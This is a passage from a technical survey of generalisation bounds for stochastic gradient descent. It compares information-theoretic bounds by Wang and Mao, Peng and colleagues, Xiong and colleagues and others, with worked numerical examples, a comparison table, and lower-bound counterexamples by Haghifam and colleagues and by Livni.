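The conflict is real, because SGD with so little total movement may hardly train. If the loss is $w^2/4$ for every example and SGD starts from $w=1$, many small steps with $\eta T=1$ reduce $w$ only to about 0.61, where the loss is 0.092, and adding more data doesn't help. This is a case of a general lower bound in Kornowski and Shamir (2026), *Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal*. For 1-Lipschitz convex losses on a domain of diameter 2, the worst-case error is at least $1/(4e^2\sum_t\eta_t)$ once the step sizes add up to at least $1/2$.

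The best compromise is to let $\eta T$ grow like $n^{1/5}$, which means a learning rate of order $n^{-4/5}$. The bounds on the gap and on the training error are then both of order $n^{-1/5}$. For a million examples, $n^{-1/5}$ is about 0.06, ignoring constants.

This detour is unnecessary for a single pass over a convex problem, because each new example is an independent draw from the population and convergence theorems can therefore bound the test loss directly. With learning rate $1/(\beta\log_2T)$, Attia and colleagues bound the last iterate's excess test loss in the interpolation regime by $6\beta D^2\log_2(T)/T$, which is about 0.00012 after a million steps if $\beta=D=1$.

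Noise at the optimum slows convergence. Garrigos, Cortild and colleagues (2025), in *Last-Iterate Complexity of SGD for Convex and Smooth Stochastic Problems*, let the single-example gradients at $w^\star$ have variance $\sigma_\star^2$. For $\eta=1/(c\beta\sqrt T)$ with $c\ge2$, they bound the last iterate's excess loss by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\left(9c\beta D^2+\frac{67\,\sigma_\star^2\log(T+1)}{c\beta}\right).$$

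With $\beta=D=\sigma_\star=1$ and $c=10$, this is 0.18 after a million steps. The theorem applies to the test loss if every example is new, and to the training loss if SGD draws examples from the training set with replacement. When it applies to the training loss, $w^\star$ and $\sigma_\star$ refer to that loss, and bounding the test loss still requires a bound on the gap between the two. Corollary 2 doesn't give one, because sampling with replacement repeats some examples.

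Large constant learning rates were harder to analyse. For $\eta=1/\beta$ in the interpolation regime, Attia and colleagues obtained a bound of $3\beta D^2/\sqrt T$. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) improved this to $1056\,\beta D^2\log^3(eT)/T$, which matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Because of the factor 1056, the new bound is smaller only after about $2\times10^{14}$ steps.

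Training a deep network is not a convex problem, so the training loss has to be measured. Even in convex problems, the sum of the training loss and the absolute gap can greatly overestimate the test loss. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Koren, Livni and colleagues, 2022) gives a non-smooth convex problem in which one pass of SGD gets within order $1/\sqrt n$ of the best test loss while the training loss stays a constant amount above its minimum. Nearly every parameter vector in the domain has a low test loss, but SGD moves to one that does badly on the examples it has just used. The gap is therefore large and negative, and a bound on its absolute value cannot show that the test loss is low.

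## Theorems that replace the gradient sensitivity term

The sensitivity term in the 2021 bound comes from the separate noise of the ghost run. For a network with more parameters than training examples, this term alone can exceed the largest possible generalisation gap. Wang and Mao (2021) proved a bound without the ghost run's noise, and so without the sensitivity term, in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*.

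### Dispersion around a mean over runs

Wang and Mao use the same noisy path, $\widetilde W_t=W_t+\xi_t$. At each step they bound how much the next noisy update reveals about the training set to someone who already knows $\widetilde W_t$. This information is a difference of two entropies. To someone without the training set, the update has at most the entropy of a Gaussian with the same mean squared distance from some reference point. To someone with the training set, the update is still at least as random as the fresh noise $\varepsilon_t$. Let $G_t=g(W_t,B_t)$ be the minibatch gradient, and let $\Omega$ be a reference gradient that may depend on $\widetilde W_t$ but on nothing else about the run. The difference is then at most

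$$\frac d2\,\mathbb{E}\log\Big(1+\frac{\eta_t^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|G_t-\Omega\|^2\,\big|\,\widetilde W_t\big]}{d\,\sigma_t^2}\Big).$$

For their main theorem, Wang and Mao set $\Omega=\mathbb{E}[G_t]$, the average minibatch gradient at step $t$ over independent runs, each with a new training set. The gradient dispersion around this mean is

$$U_t=\mathbb{E}\|G_t-\mathbb{E}[G_t]\|^2,$$

and their Theorem 2 is

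$$|\mathrm{gen}|\le\sqrt{\frac{R^2d}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log\Big(1+\frac{\eta_t^2U_t}{d\,\sigma_t^2}\Big)}+\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_{\sigma_{1:T}}(W_T,S')-\Delta_{\sigma_{1:T}}(W_T,S)\big]\Big|.$$

The flatness term is unchanged. The one-parameter problem, with four steps at learning rate $1/4$, shows how much the trajectory term improves. The table gives the information in the last noisy point, in nats, and three upper bounds on that information.

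| Noise variance per step | Exact | 2021 bound | New dispersion, no logarithm | New dispersion, with logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.92 | 131 | 39 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 11 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 3.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The 2021 bound never falls below 3 at constant noise, while the new bound has no such lower limit. The logarithm helps only when the noise is small.

The price is a different dispersion. During the first pass over the data, it splits exactly into

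$$U_t=\mathbb{E}[V_t(W_t)]+\mathbb{E}\big\|\bar g(W_t)-\mathbb{E}[\bar g(W_t)]\big\|^2.$$

The left part is the dispersion from the 2021 theorem, and the right part is the variance of the population gradient between runs. The new bound therefore replaces the population gradient's change under artificial noise with its actual variation between runs. In the one-parameter problem, this variance adds 0, 4, 5 and 5.25 to a dispersion of 16.

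This replacement can worsen the bound when runs drift far apart. With the published constant $4R^2$ in the 2021 theorem, the new trajectory term can exceed the old one only if the variance between runs exceeds $3V_t+4\Gamma_{\sigma_{1:t}}$ on average at some step. That could easily happen with random starting points, because two networks with different initial weights may have unrelated gradients at the same step. But the starting point and the order of the minibatches are independent of the training set, so the proof can treat both as known and average only over runs that share them.

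On later passes, the new dispersion can also be smaller than the old one. For example, full-batch training on 1, 2, 3, 6 ends at 3, where the old dispersion is 4 because the population gradient is 2. Every such run ends with a training gradient of zero, whatever its training set, so $U_t=0$. This makes the bound smaller but loses a useful property of the 2021 dispersion, which can stay large after a network has memorised random labels. $U_t$ vanishes once every run fits its training data, so any difference in the bound between true and random labels must come from earlier in training or from the flatness term.

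Estimating $\mathbb{E}[G_t]$ requires many training runs on new data. The proof also allows $\Omega=0$, which replaces $U_t$ with the mean squared length of the minibatch gradient. This mean is never smaller than $U_t$, but a single training run gives an unbiased estimate of it.

### The optimised bound

The choice of noise level remains. Wang and Mao use $\log(1+x)\le x$, constant noise and a second-order approximation of the loss around $W_T$. They also assume that noise does not lower the expected test loss at the last iterate, so they can drop the test loss from the flatness term. With $h=\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2L_S(W_T)]$, this leaves

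$$\mathrm{gen}\lesssim\frac1\sigma\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{n}\sum_t\eta_t^2U_t}+\frac{T\sigma^2}{2}\,h,$$

and the best $\sigma$ gives

$$\mathrm{gen}\lesssim\frac32\left(\frac{R^2T}{n}\,h\sum_t\eta_t^2U_t\right)^{1/3}.$$

The noise level no longer appears, leaving a product of two measurable quantities, the dispersion along the path and the curvature of the training loss at the path's end.

In the previous section's example, with a million training examples and $R=\beta=\eta T=v=b=1$, smoothness alone guarantees only $h\le d$. Runs that share a starting point hardly drift apart, so $U_t\approx1$. For ten million parameters, the new formula gives 3.2 and the 2021 bound gives 8.3. Both are vacuous, since the gap cannot exceed 2. The new bound is below 2 only with fewer than about 2.4 parameters per training example, compared with 0.22 for the 2021 bound. The logarithm makes no difference because the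 ratio inside it is below one in a million.

A measured Hessian trace helps more. If ten eigenvalues are 1 and the rest are 0.001, then $h\approx10{,}010$ and the formula gives 0.32. However, the noise vector that gives 0.32 has length about 15, so the second-order approximation is as doubtful as before.

The dependence on the learning rate has not improved much either. For one pass with batch size 1 and $\eta=1/\sqrt n$, the optimised bound stays constant as $n$ grows, as the 2021 bound does. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) likewise concludes that the analyses after 2021 improved the bound without reaching tight rates.

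For simple networks, Wang and Mao replace both the dispersion and the curvature with more familiar quantities. Take linear regression with inputs of length 1 and loss $\frac12(y-w\cdot x)^2$. The Hessian trace is exactly 1 in any dimension, and the squared gradient is twice the loss, so

$$\mathrm{gen}\lesssim3\left(\frac{R^2T}{4n}\sum_t\eta_t^2\,\mathbb{E}[L_S(W_t)]\right)^{1/3}.$$

As in Lei and Ying's stability theorem, fast training tightens the bound. Over 10,000 steps at a constant learning rate, a loss that falls like $1/t$ gives a bound about ten times smaller than a loss that stays at 1. In a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights, the fraction of active hidden units multiplies both the curvature and the squared gradients. Wang and Mao take this as theoretical support for the idea that sparsely activated networks generalise better.

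These two results need a correction before they apply to regression. The squared loss does not satisfy the subgaussian condition with a single $R$ for all $w$, for the same reason as in the one-parameter problem. Capping the loss would restore the condition but also change the Hessian.

### Treating minibatch noise as Gaussian

Virtual noise has no natural size or shape, and SGD already has noise of its own, since each minibatch gradient differs from the full training gradient. Wang and Mao (2022), in *Two Facets of SDE Under an Information-Theoretic Lens*, use this sampling noise in place of virtual noise. They replace SGD with the model

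$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\nabla L_S(W_t)+\eta\,C_t^{1/2}N_t,$$

where $N_t$ is a standard Gaussian vector and $C_t$ is the covariance of the minibatch gradient around the training gradient. This is a discrete version of a stochastic differential equation (SDE), an equation for a path that random noise pushes continuously. Earlier theory shows that for small learning rates the SDE and SGD have similar distributions. Wang and Mao also trained image classifiers with both and found similar accuracy.

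Because the model adds real noise, its bounds have neither a sensitivity term nor a flatness term. They apply to the model's generalisation gap, and to SGD's only to the extent that the two gaps match.

For the path bound, Wang and Mao compare each noisy gradient with a Gaussian centred on the population gradient. Let $\Sigma_t^\mu$ be the covariance of single-example gradients over the whole population at $W_t$, and give the reference Gaussian covariance $\Sigma_t^\mu/b$. Their Theorem 3.2 then amounts to

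$$\mathrm{gen}\le\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{n}\sum_t\mathbb{E}\log\frac{\det(\Sigma_t^\mu/b)}{\det C_t}}.$$

The bound is small if the gradients vary across the training set as they do across the population.

The full relative entropy at each step has another part. With $\delta_t=\nabla L_S(W_t)-\bar g(W_t)$, it is

$$\frac12\left[\log\frac{\det(\Sigma_t^\mu/b)}{\det C_t}+b\operatorname{tr}\Big((\Sigma_t^\mu)^{-1}\big(C_t+\delta_t\delta_t^\top\big)\Big)-d\right].$$

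The trace part cancels $d$ on average if $W_t$ is independent of the training set. This independence holds at the starting point but not afterwards, because every step of the model uses the gradient of the whole training set. The short formula is therefore unproven for later steps, while the full expression remains valid. Wang and Mao also define the logarithmic terms through the diagonal entries of the covariance matrices, which agrees with the determinant only if the matrices are diagonal. If the gradient noise is correlated across coordinates, the diagonal version understates $-\log\det C_t$.

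On the training set 1, 2, 3, 6 with batch size 1, the gradient variance is 14, the population value is 16 and $\delta_t=-2$. The full expression gives 0.13 nats per step, or about 130 nats after a thousand steps, at any learning rate. The learning rate cancels because it multiplies both the gradient and the noise. Halving it and taking twice as many steps therefore doubles the sum, if each step still adds the same amount.

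A more basic problem is that the matrix $C_t$ has rank at most $n-1$, so in a network with more parameters than training examples it is singular and the bound is infinite. Wang and Mao acknowledge that they need an invertible covariance. They suggest restricting the analysis to a lower-dimensional subspace in which training takes place, but leave the theory of such subspaces open.

### A bound from the final state

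If training continues long enough near one minimum of the training loss, the SDE settles into a stationary distribution and the number of steps no longer matters. Near a minimum $w_S^*$, Wang and Mao approximate the loss by a quadratic function, which makes this distribution Gaussian with mean $w_S^*$ and some covariance $\Lambda_S$. Let $\Lambda_\mu$ be the covariance of the last iterate over all training sets together. Comparing the two Gaussians gives

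$$\mathrm{gen}\le\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\log\frac{\det\Lambda_\mu}{\det\Lambda_S}}.$$

(The constant in their Theorem 4.1 is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$, but the one above follows from the calculation and agrees with their Corollary 4.2.)

The bound compares the variance of the last iterate over all training sets with its variance on a fixed one. In the one-parameter problem with $n=4$ and learning rate $1/4$, long training on a fixed dataset leaves an average variance of 1 around the sample mean, and the sample mean has variance 1 across datasets. The total variance is 2, so the information is roughly $\frac12\log2\approx0.35$ nats however long training lasts.

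Three further conditions simplify $\Lambda_S$ to $\frac{\eta}{2b}I$:

- The Hessian at the minimum commutes with $\Lambda_S$.
- The Hessian equals the covariance of the single-example gradients, which is roughly true near a minimum for the cross-entropy loss used in classification.
- The learning rate is far below 2 divided by the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

With these conditions, Wang and Mao also obtain a bound that resembles stability. Let $w_{-i}^*$ be the minimum after removing training example $i$, chosen at random. If the loss lies between 0 and $M$, then

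$$\mathrm{gen}\le M\sqrt{\frac{b}{2\eta}}\;\mathbb{E}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\|w_S^*-w_{-i}^*\|^2\,\big|\,S,i\big]}.$$

If removing one example moves the minimum by a distance of order $1/n$, the bound is also of order $1/n$ and contains no Lipschitz constant. The factor $\sqrt{b/\eta}$ comes from using noise to hide the change. As the learning rate falls to zero, the noise around the minimum disappears and the bound goes to infinity.

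The final-state bounds avoid the sum over steps, but they give no information about the path training took. They also require a stationary distribution, which a run may not have reached if it stops early or cuts its learning rate shortly before the end.

### Noise on the last iterate only

There is also a way to leave out the path for SGD itself. Neu and colleagues proved a version of their theorem that adds virtual noise with covariance $\Sigma$ once, to the last iterate. Its trajectory term is

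$$\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\|W_T-\mathbb{E}[W_T]\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}^2},$$

and the flatness term uses the same noise. In the one-parameter problem with noise variance 4, this corresponds to 0.17 nats, close to the exact 0.14. Wang and Mao's sum over the path gives 1.6 nats for the same total noise.

The best $\Sigma$ would put most of its noise in directions where the loss is flat. But one matrix has to serve every run, and different runs can end at minima that are flat in different directions. Suppose that moving one unit costs 100 in a sharp direction and 1 in a flat one, and that half the runs are sharp in each of two directions. A fixed direction costs 50.5 on average, while choosing the direction separately for each run costs 1. In general,

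$$\min_A\mathbb{E}_X[f(X;A)]\ge\mathbb{E}_X\big[\min_A f(X;A)\big].$$

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built their proof on this inequality in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, first presented in 2025. They also point out that making separate choices for each run avoids a source of error in estimating the bound. A full covariance matrix has on the order of $d^2$ entries, and fitting it to a few training runs would make the estimated bound look better than it is.

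### The omniscient trajectory

Peng and colleagues keep the Gaussian noise fixed and first shift the path that it covers. At each step they add a vector $a_t$, which may depend on the training set, the minibatches and the whole run, including steps that have not happened yet. They therefore call the shifted path an omniscient trajectory. Its last point is $W_T+A$, where $A=\sum_ta_t$. With accumulated noise $\xi_T$ as before, their Theorem 1 is

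$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{gen}(W_T)\le{}&\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{n}\sum_t\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big\|\eta_t(G_t-\mathbb{E}[G_t])-a_t\big\|^2}\\&+\big[\mathrm{gen}(W_T)-\mathrm{gen}(W_T+A)\big]\\&+\big[\mathrm{gen}(W_T+A)-\mathrm{gen}(W_T+A+\xi_T)\big].\end{aligned}$$

The shift can cancel part of each gradient's deviation from the mean over runs, which lowers the trajectory term. The middle line is the penalty for the shift, and the bottom line is the flatness term at the shifted point. If the shift is zero, the result is Wang and Mao's bound without the logarithm. The shift may depend on the data because the proof needs randomness only from the Gaussian noise, which stays independent of everything else.

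The theorem becomes trivial for an extreme choice of $a_t$. If $a_t=\eta_t(G_t-\mathbb{E}[G_t])$, every run from the same starting point moves to the same average endpoint, which contains no information about the training set and so has no generalisation gap. The trajectory and flatness terms are then both zero and the penalty equals $\mathrm{gen}(W_T)$, so the theorem only bounds the gap by itself.

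Useful shifts lie between this extreme and no shift. Peng and colleagues' Theorem 2 chooses one by approximating the losses to second order. Its constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight goes to reducing the trajectory term. Leaving aside a correction for the gradients at $W_T$, the shift cancels a fraction

$$\frac{2\lambda c}{2\lambda c+h_j},\qquad c=\frac32\left(\frac{R^2|\operatorname{tr}H|}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

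of the last iterate's deviation along a Hessian direction with curvature $h_j$. For $R=1$, 50,000 examples and a trace of 1,000, $c$ is about 0.41. At $\lambda=1$, the shift then removes 99 per cent of the deviation in a direction with curvature 0.01, but less than 0.1 per cent where the curvature is 1,000.

The bound depends on how the variation between runs aligns with curvature. Suppose two directions have curvatures 1 and 100, and the last iterate's variance across runs is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in the other. If the larger variance is in the flat direction, the curvature-weighted variance is $1\times1+0.01\times100=2$. If it is in the sharp direction, the total is 100.01. A simple measure of flatness, such as the Hessian trace, is the same in both cases. Peng and colleagues conclude that a model generalises better if its minima are flat and its weights vary between runs mostly along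 the flat directions.

This is the most specific account of flatness among these theorems, but Peng and colleagues' numerical evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Their tightest reported values use $\lambda=10^9$. With the numbers above, the shift then cancels all but about a millionth of the deviation even at curvature 1,000, which is very close to the empty case, where the bound equals the gap automatically. They acknowledge that the penalty, which they estimate from population gradients using held-out data, makes up most of their bound. At this setting, the bound's agreement with the true gap mostly tests how well a second-order approximation estimates the gap, and provides little evidence that information along the path explains it.

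For convex problems, the technique also recovers a $1/\sqrt n$ rate for gradient descent, which earlier information-theoretic bounds could not give.

### Noise that follows the training history

In the omniscient trajectory, the centre of the noise adapts to the run but its covariance does not. Partohaghighi lets the covariance $\Sigma_t$ adapt too, as long as it depends only on what happened before step $t$. For example, it could follow a moving average of squared gradients, as the parameter scaling in Adam does. The theorem keeps the gradient sensitivity, but both it and the dispersion now use the current covariance and condition on the run's history $\mathcal H_{t-1}$:

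$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\bar g(W_t+\xi_t)-\bar g(W_t)\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}}^2\,\big|\,\mathcal H_{t-1}\big],\qquad\mathbb{E}\big[\|g(W_t,B_t)-\bar g(W_t)\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}}^2\,\big|\,\mathcal H_{t-1}\big].$$

Noise can now be large in directions where gradients have recently varied a lot, which reduces the weight of those directions in both terms.

Because this noise depends on the data, each step generally adds the covariance-comparison term given earlier, which measures the mismatch between $\Sigma_t$ and the covariance of a reference process that does not depend on the data. Even small mismatches add up. Halving the noise variance in a single direction, relative to the reference, adds $\frac12(\frac12-1+\log2)\approx0.097$ nats per step. Halving it in ten directions reaches 1,200 nats, the most that a guarantee of 0.1 on MNIST allows, in about 1,240 steps, while one pass with single examples takes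 60,000.

A rule that uses only the noisy path avoids this drawback, but the noise that makes the bound small also makes the gradients hard to estimate from that path. If the squared gradient step in one coordinate is 1 per cent of the noise variance, estimating it from the path's movements takes about 20,000 steps just to bring the standard error down to the size of the quantity itself. Pooling many coordinates would reduce the number of steps, but the adaptation would be less detailed.

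Partohaghighi's theorem does not show that adapting the noise makes the bound smaller for a real network.

### Fresh noise at every step

In the constructions that sum over the path, the virtual noise accumulates, so the flatness term usually grows with training time. Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning*, try to prevent this with what they call type II perturbed minibatch SGD, or T2pm-SGD. It perturbs each true iterate separately:

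$$\check W_t=W_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad\varepsilon_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_t^2I).$$

Here $\sigma_t$ and $\eta_t$ belong to the step that produces $W_t$. For a loss of absolute value at most $c_0$, and with $c_1$ bounding certain averaged gradient differences, Xiong and colleagues state that the trajectory term after $k$ steps is at most

$$\frac{c_0c_1}{n}\Big(2\sum_{t\le k}\delta_t\,\eta_t/\sigma_t^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad\delta_t\le\eta_t.$$

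The flatness term contains only the last noise level, $\sigma_k$. For fixed noise and a fixed number of steps, the stated trajectory term has order $1/n$. If all noise levels have order $n^{-\gamma}$ and the curvature stays bounded, the trajectory term has order $n^{-(1-\gamma)}$ and the flatness term has order $n^{-2\gamma}$. The best choice, $\gamma=1/3$, gives the paper's overall rate of $n^{-2/3}$.

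These theorems cannot be correct as stated. The earlier noise levels appear only in denominators, so making them very large removes the entire training history from the bound without increasing any other term. Suppose a network has memorised random labels, and we add one more step with a tiny learning rate $\eta$. With very large earlier noise and $\sigma_k^2=\eta$, the trajectory term is at most about $\sqrt2\,c_0c_1\sqrt\eta/n$. Both terms in the bound tend to zero as $\eta$ does, but the extra step hardly changes the network, so its generalisation gap stays large.

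The proof for bounded losses has an error in the step from one iterate to the next. Xiong and colleagues bound the relative entropy between the true iterates of two runs by the relative entropy between the noisy ones. But recovering $W_{t-1}$ from $\check W_{t-1}$ requires subtracting the same noise that was added, which restores the information that the noise had obscured. Without noise, the relative entropy between two different points is infinite. Their proof for subgaussian losses has a similar flaw. It treats the noise and the training set as independent even after fixing the noisy position, which depends on both.

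The bound from Neu and colleagues above is a correct bound for noise on the last iterate alone, and the training history enters it through the variance of $W_T$ across runs. Again with bounded curvature, the best rate from this bound is $n^{-1/3}$ if the variance does not shrink with $n$, and $n^{-2/3}$ if it shrinks like $1/n$, as it does for a sample mean. The rate that Xiong and colleagues state is therefore attainable, but only with the additional assumption that training on different datasets leads to nearly the same parameters.

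### Entropy flow

An early step counts in full in the sums over the path, even if later training erases its effect. Dupuis, Haddouche and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations*, obtain bounds in which the contributions of early steps shrink as training continues. They track the relative entropy between the distribution of the current parameters and a fixed distribution $\pi$, which is the equilibrium of a reference process that does not use the training set.

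Two effects change the relative entropy over time. The data push SGD away from the reference process, which raises it by an amount $\Delta_S(t)$ per unit of time, and the reference process's pull towards equilibrium lowers it. If this pull removes at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the relative entropy per unit of time, then with probability at least $1-\zeta$ over the training set, the average gap at time $T$ is, up to a constant, at most

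$$\sqrt{\frac1n\left(\int_0^Te^{-\gamma(T-t)}\Delta_S(t)\,dt+\log\frac3\zeta\right)}.$$

A term for the starting distribution disappears if training starts from $\pi$. With $\gamma=0.01$ and constant $\Delta_S$, the integral is at most $100\,\Delta_S$, however long training lasts.

To work in continuous time, Dupuis and colleagues draw the number of SGD steps from a Poisson distribution. The bound therefore covers an average over nearby stopping times, not exactly the last iterate. If the mean is 10,000 steps, the standard deviation is 100. The algorithm must also follow the same rule at every step, which rules out a changing learning rate.

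For SGD with a regularisation term that pulls the parameters back, the resulting bound depends on averaged norms of the stochastic gradients. It does not require the population gradient, but it assumes a regularity condition and that gradients grow at most linearly with the parameters. How quickly the contributions of old steps fade also depends on $\gamma$. If the reference process approaches equilibrium very slowly, these contributions hardly fade, and the integral grows almost in proportion to training time.

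The table compares what each bound sums or measures, what it assumes beyond a subgaussian or bounded loss, and which quantities cannot be computed from the training set alone.

| Bound | What it sums or measures | Main assumptions | Population quantities needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neu and colleagues, 2021 theorem | Gradient sensitivity and dispersion around the population gradient | Noise fixed in advance | Population gradient; test loss near the last iterate |
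| Wang and Mao, logarithmic form | Logarithm of the dispersion around the mean over runs | Noise fixed in advance | Mean gradient over new training sets, unless the reference is zero; test loss near the last iterate |
| Wang and Mao, cube-root form | Dispersion times the Hessian trace of the training loss | Second-order approximation; noise does not lower test loss | Mean gradient over new training sets, or none with a zero reference |
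| Wang and Mao, SDE path | Mismatch between training and population gradient covariances | Gaussian minibatch noise with an invertible covariance; independence for the short form | Population gradient covariance, and population gradient in the full form |
| Wang and Mao, SDE final state | Variation of the last iterate within and across training sets | Stationary distribution near a quadratic minimum | New training sets; the version that removes one example needs only retraining |
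| Peng and colleagues | Gradient deviations left after a shift, plus the shift's effect on the gap | Noise fixed in advance; smooth losses for the Hessian form | Population gradient and Hessian; mean movement over runs |
| Partohaghighi | Sensitivity, dispersion and covariance mismatch | Noise depends only on the past | Population gradient; test loss near the last iterate |
| Xiong and colleagues | Squared learning rates divided by noise variances, times a bound on gradient differences | Bounded gradient differences; the proof fails | Test loss near the last iterate |
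| Dupuis and colleagues | Stochastic gradient norms | Random number of steps; constant learning rate; regularisation | None |

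## Lower bounds and counterexamples

A bound can be loose because one step in its proof is loose or because the proof method cannot give a better bound. To tell which, researchers construct problems in which an algorithm provably generalises and work out the smallest bound the method could give. In most of these problems, the loss on each example is convex and $C$-Lipschitz, and the algorithm keeps the parameters in a ball of radius $r$ by moving any iterate that leaves the ball to the nearest point inside it. The best possible guarantee on excess test loss after $n$ examples is then of order $Cr/\sqrt n$, regardless of the number of parameters, and several algorithms achieve it.

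### A problem where no noise level helps

Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, studied the last iterate of gradient descent, which is SGD with the whole training set as its minibatch. They considered mutual information and also conditional mutual information (CMI), which Steinke and Zakynthinou had introduced to avoid infinite values. To define CMI, draw $n$ pairs of examples and flip a fair coin for each pair to decide which of the two goes into the training set. CMI is the information that the trained parameters give about the coin flips to someone who can see all the pairs. It never exceeds $n\log2$. For convex Lipschitz losses on the ball,

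$$\mathrm{gen}\le Cr\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(W;S)}{n}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathrm{gen}\le Cr\sqrt{\frac{8\,\mathrm{CMI}}{n}}.$$

In their counterexample, each example $z$ is a list of $d$ fair coin flips, written as zeros and ones, and the loss is

$$\ell(w,z)=\sum_{j=1}^d z_jw_j^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^d z_jw_j+\max\{0,w_1,\dots,w_d\}$$

with a very small $\lambda$. Gradient descent starts at zero and takes $T=2n^2$ steps with learning rate $\eta=1/(n\sqrt{5n})$. The number of parameters is enormous, $d=\frac32n^22^n$, so about $\frac32n^2$ coordinates are zero in every training example. These are the "bad" coordinates.

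A coordinate is bad if every training example is zero there, so the training data contribute nothing to the gradient in that coordinate. The linear term pushes the other coordinates slightly below zero, so the maximum is attained at the bad ones, and gradient descent moves them one at a time from 0 to $-\eta$. They stay there, so the last iterate can be used to identify every bad coordinate.

For $n=20$, there are about 629 million parameters and 600 bad coordinates, each of which ends at $-0.005$. Someone who knows the bad coordinates can tell which example in any pair was used in training, because that example is zero on all 600. The other example is zero on all of them with probability only $2^{-600}$, so CMI is close to its maximum, $n\log2$. Here $C=4$ and $r=1$, so the CMI bound stays near 9.4 however large $n$ is, although no gap in this problem can exceed 8.

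Suppose we add Gaussian noise to the last iterate. The test loss contains the term $\frac12\|w\|^2$, so a noise vector of length 0.5 raises it by about 0.125. Spread over 629 million coordinates, that noise has a standard deviation of only 0.00002 in each, so the marks at $-0.005$ still stand out by 250 standard deviations. Hiding them better would require a longer noise vector, which would raise the loss further. Haghifam and colleagues prove that, for large $n$, the information term plus the two changes in loss stays above a positive constant at every noise level, even if the noise level is chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution.

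Haghifam and colleagues add the change in test loss to the change in training loss, while the flatness term in the 2021 theorem of Neu and colleagues subtracts one from the other. In this problem moderate noise raises both losses by the same amount on average, so the 2021 flatness term would nearly vanish. The bound still fails, because the marks remain visible under moderate noise. At $n=20$ the noise begins to hide them only when its length is about twenty times the radius of the ball. With that much noise the flatness term equals the original gap, and Haghifam and colleagues use this tautology to justify counting the two changes separately.

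Replace-one stability does work here. Haghifam and colleagues quote a bound by Bassily, Feldman, Guzmán and Talwar for convex losses that need not be smooth:

$$\mathrm{gen}\le4C^2\eta\sqrt T+\frac{4C^2\eta T}{n}.$$

With the values above, the bound is about $98/\sqrt n$, which is loose but goes to zero as $n$ grows. The variants of mutual information that treat one example at a time and the standard PAC-Bayes bounds both fail on the same problem. The PAC-Bayes bounds limit the gap with high probability over the training set.

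### Accurate learners must carry information

*Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2024) shows that other accurate algorithms reveal no less about their data than gradient descent does, as measured by ordinary mutual information. It uses the loss $\|w-z\|^2$, where each coordinate of $z$ is $\pm1/\sqrt d$ with an unknown bias. The excess test loss of $w$ is its squared distance from the mean of $z$, so learning means estimating $d$ biases.

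The proof starts with one coordinate, rescaled to $\pm1$. Let its mean $P$ be uniform between $-1/3$ and $1/3$, and let $\hat f$ be any estimate of $P$ from draws $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$. A "fingerprinting" lemma from research on privacy attacks gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-9P^2}{9-9P^2}\,(\hat f-P)\sum_{i=1}^n(Z_i-P)+(\hat f-P)^2\right]\ge\frac1{27}.$$

The number $1/27$ is the variance of $P$, which is also the squared error of someone who ignores the data and always answers 0. So an estimate can do better than that only if its error is correlated with the sample. Livni then shows that correlation implies information: if $X$ has mean zero and absolute value at most 1, $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]\le1$ and $\mathbb{E}[XY]=\rho$, then $I(X;Y)\ge\rho^4/8$. Adding up the coordinates shows that for any algorithm with expected excess test loss at most $\epsilon$ on every distribution, there is a distribution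 with

$$I(W;S)\ge c\,\frac{d}{\epsilon^5n^6}.$$

The constant $c$ in the proof is about $3\times10^{-29}$, so the explicit inequality matters only for extremely large $d$. It still shows that the information must grow with the number of parameters, although the number of examples needed for learning does not.

The sample mean shows the problem at a more ordinary scale. With 100 examples, a million coordinates and no bias, the true generalisation gap is 0.02. The sample mean carries about 3.03 nats of information about the sample per coordinate, or about three million in total, so the bound of Xu and Raginsky is 492. Adding Gaussian noise reduces the information, but the bound falls to 4, the largest possible loss, only when the noise vector has length about 5, even though the sample mean lies in a ball of radius 1. Livni makes the general point that noise either ruins the algorithm or is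 too small to remove enough information.

An older, standard argument shows that the generalisation gap for this loss is of order $1/\sqrt n$ uniformly over all $w$ in the ball, with no dependence on $d$. A finer version of Livni's analysis shows that the mutual information bound can at best guarantee an excess test loss of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. Rounding the parameters to a grid and counting the grid points also gives the rate $\sqrt{d/n}$.

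### Memorising a fraction of the training set

A large mutual information could come from a single example, since one example with $d$ coordinates can contain $d$ bits. CMI better measures how many examples are memorised because each pair contributes at most one bit. Livni left open whether an algorithm could reach the optimal test loss with a CMI well below $\sqrt n$.

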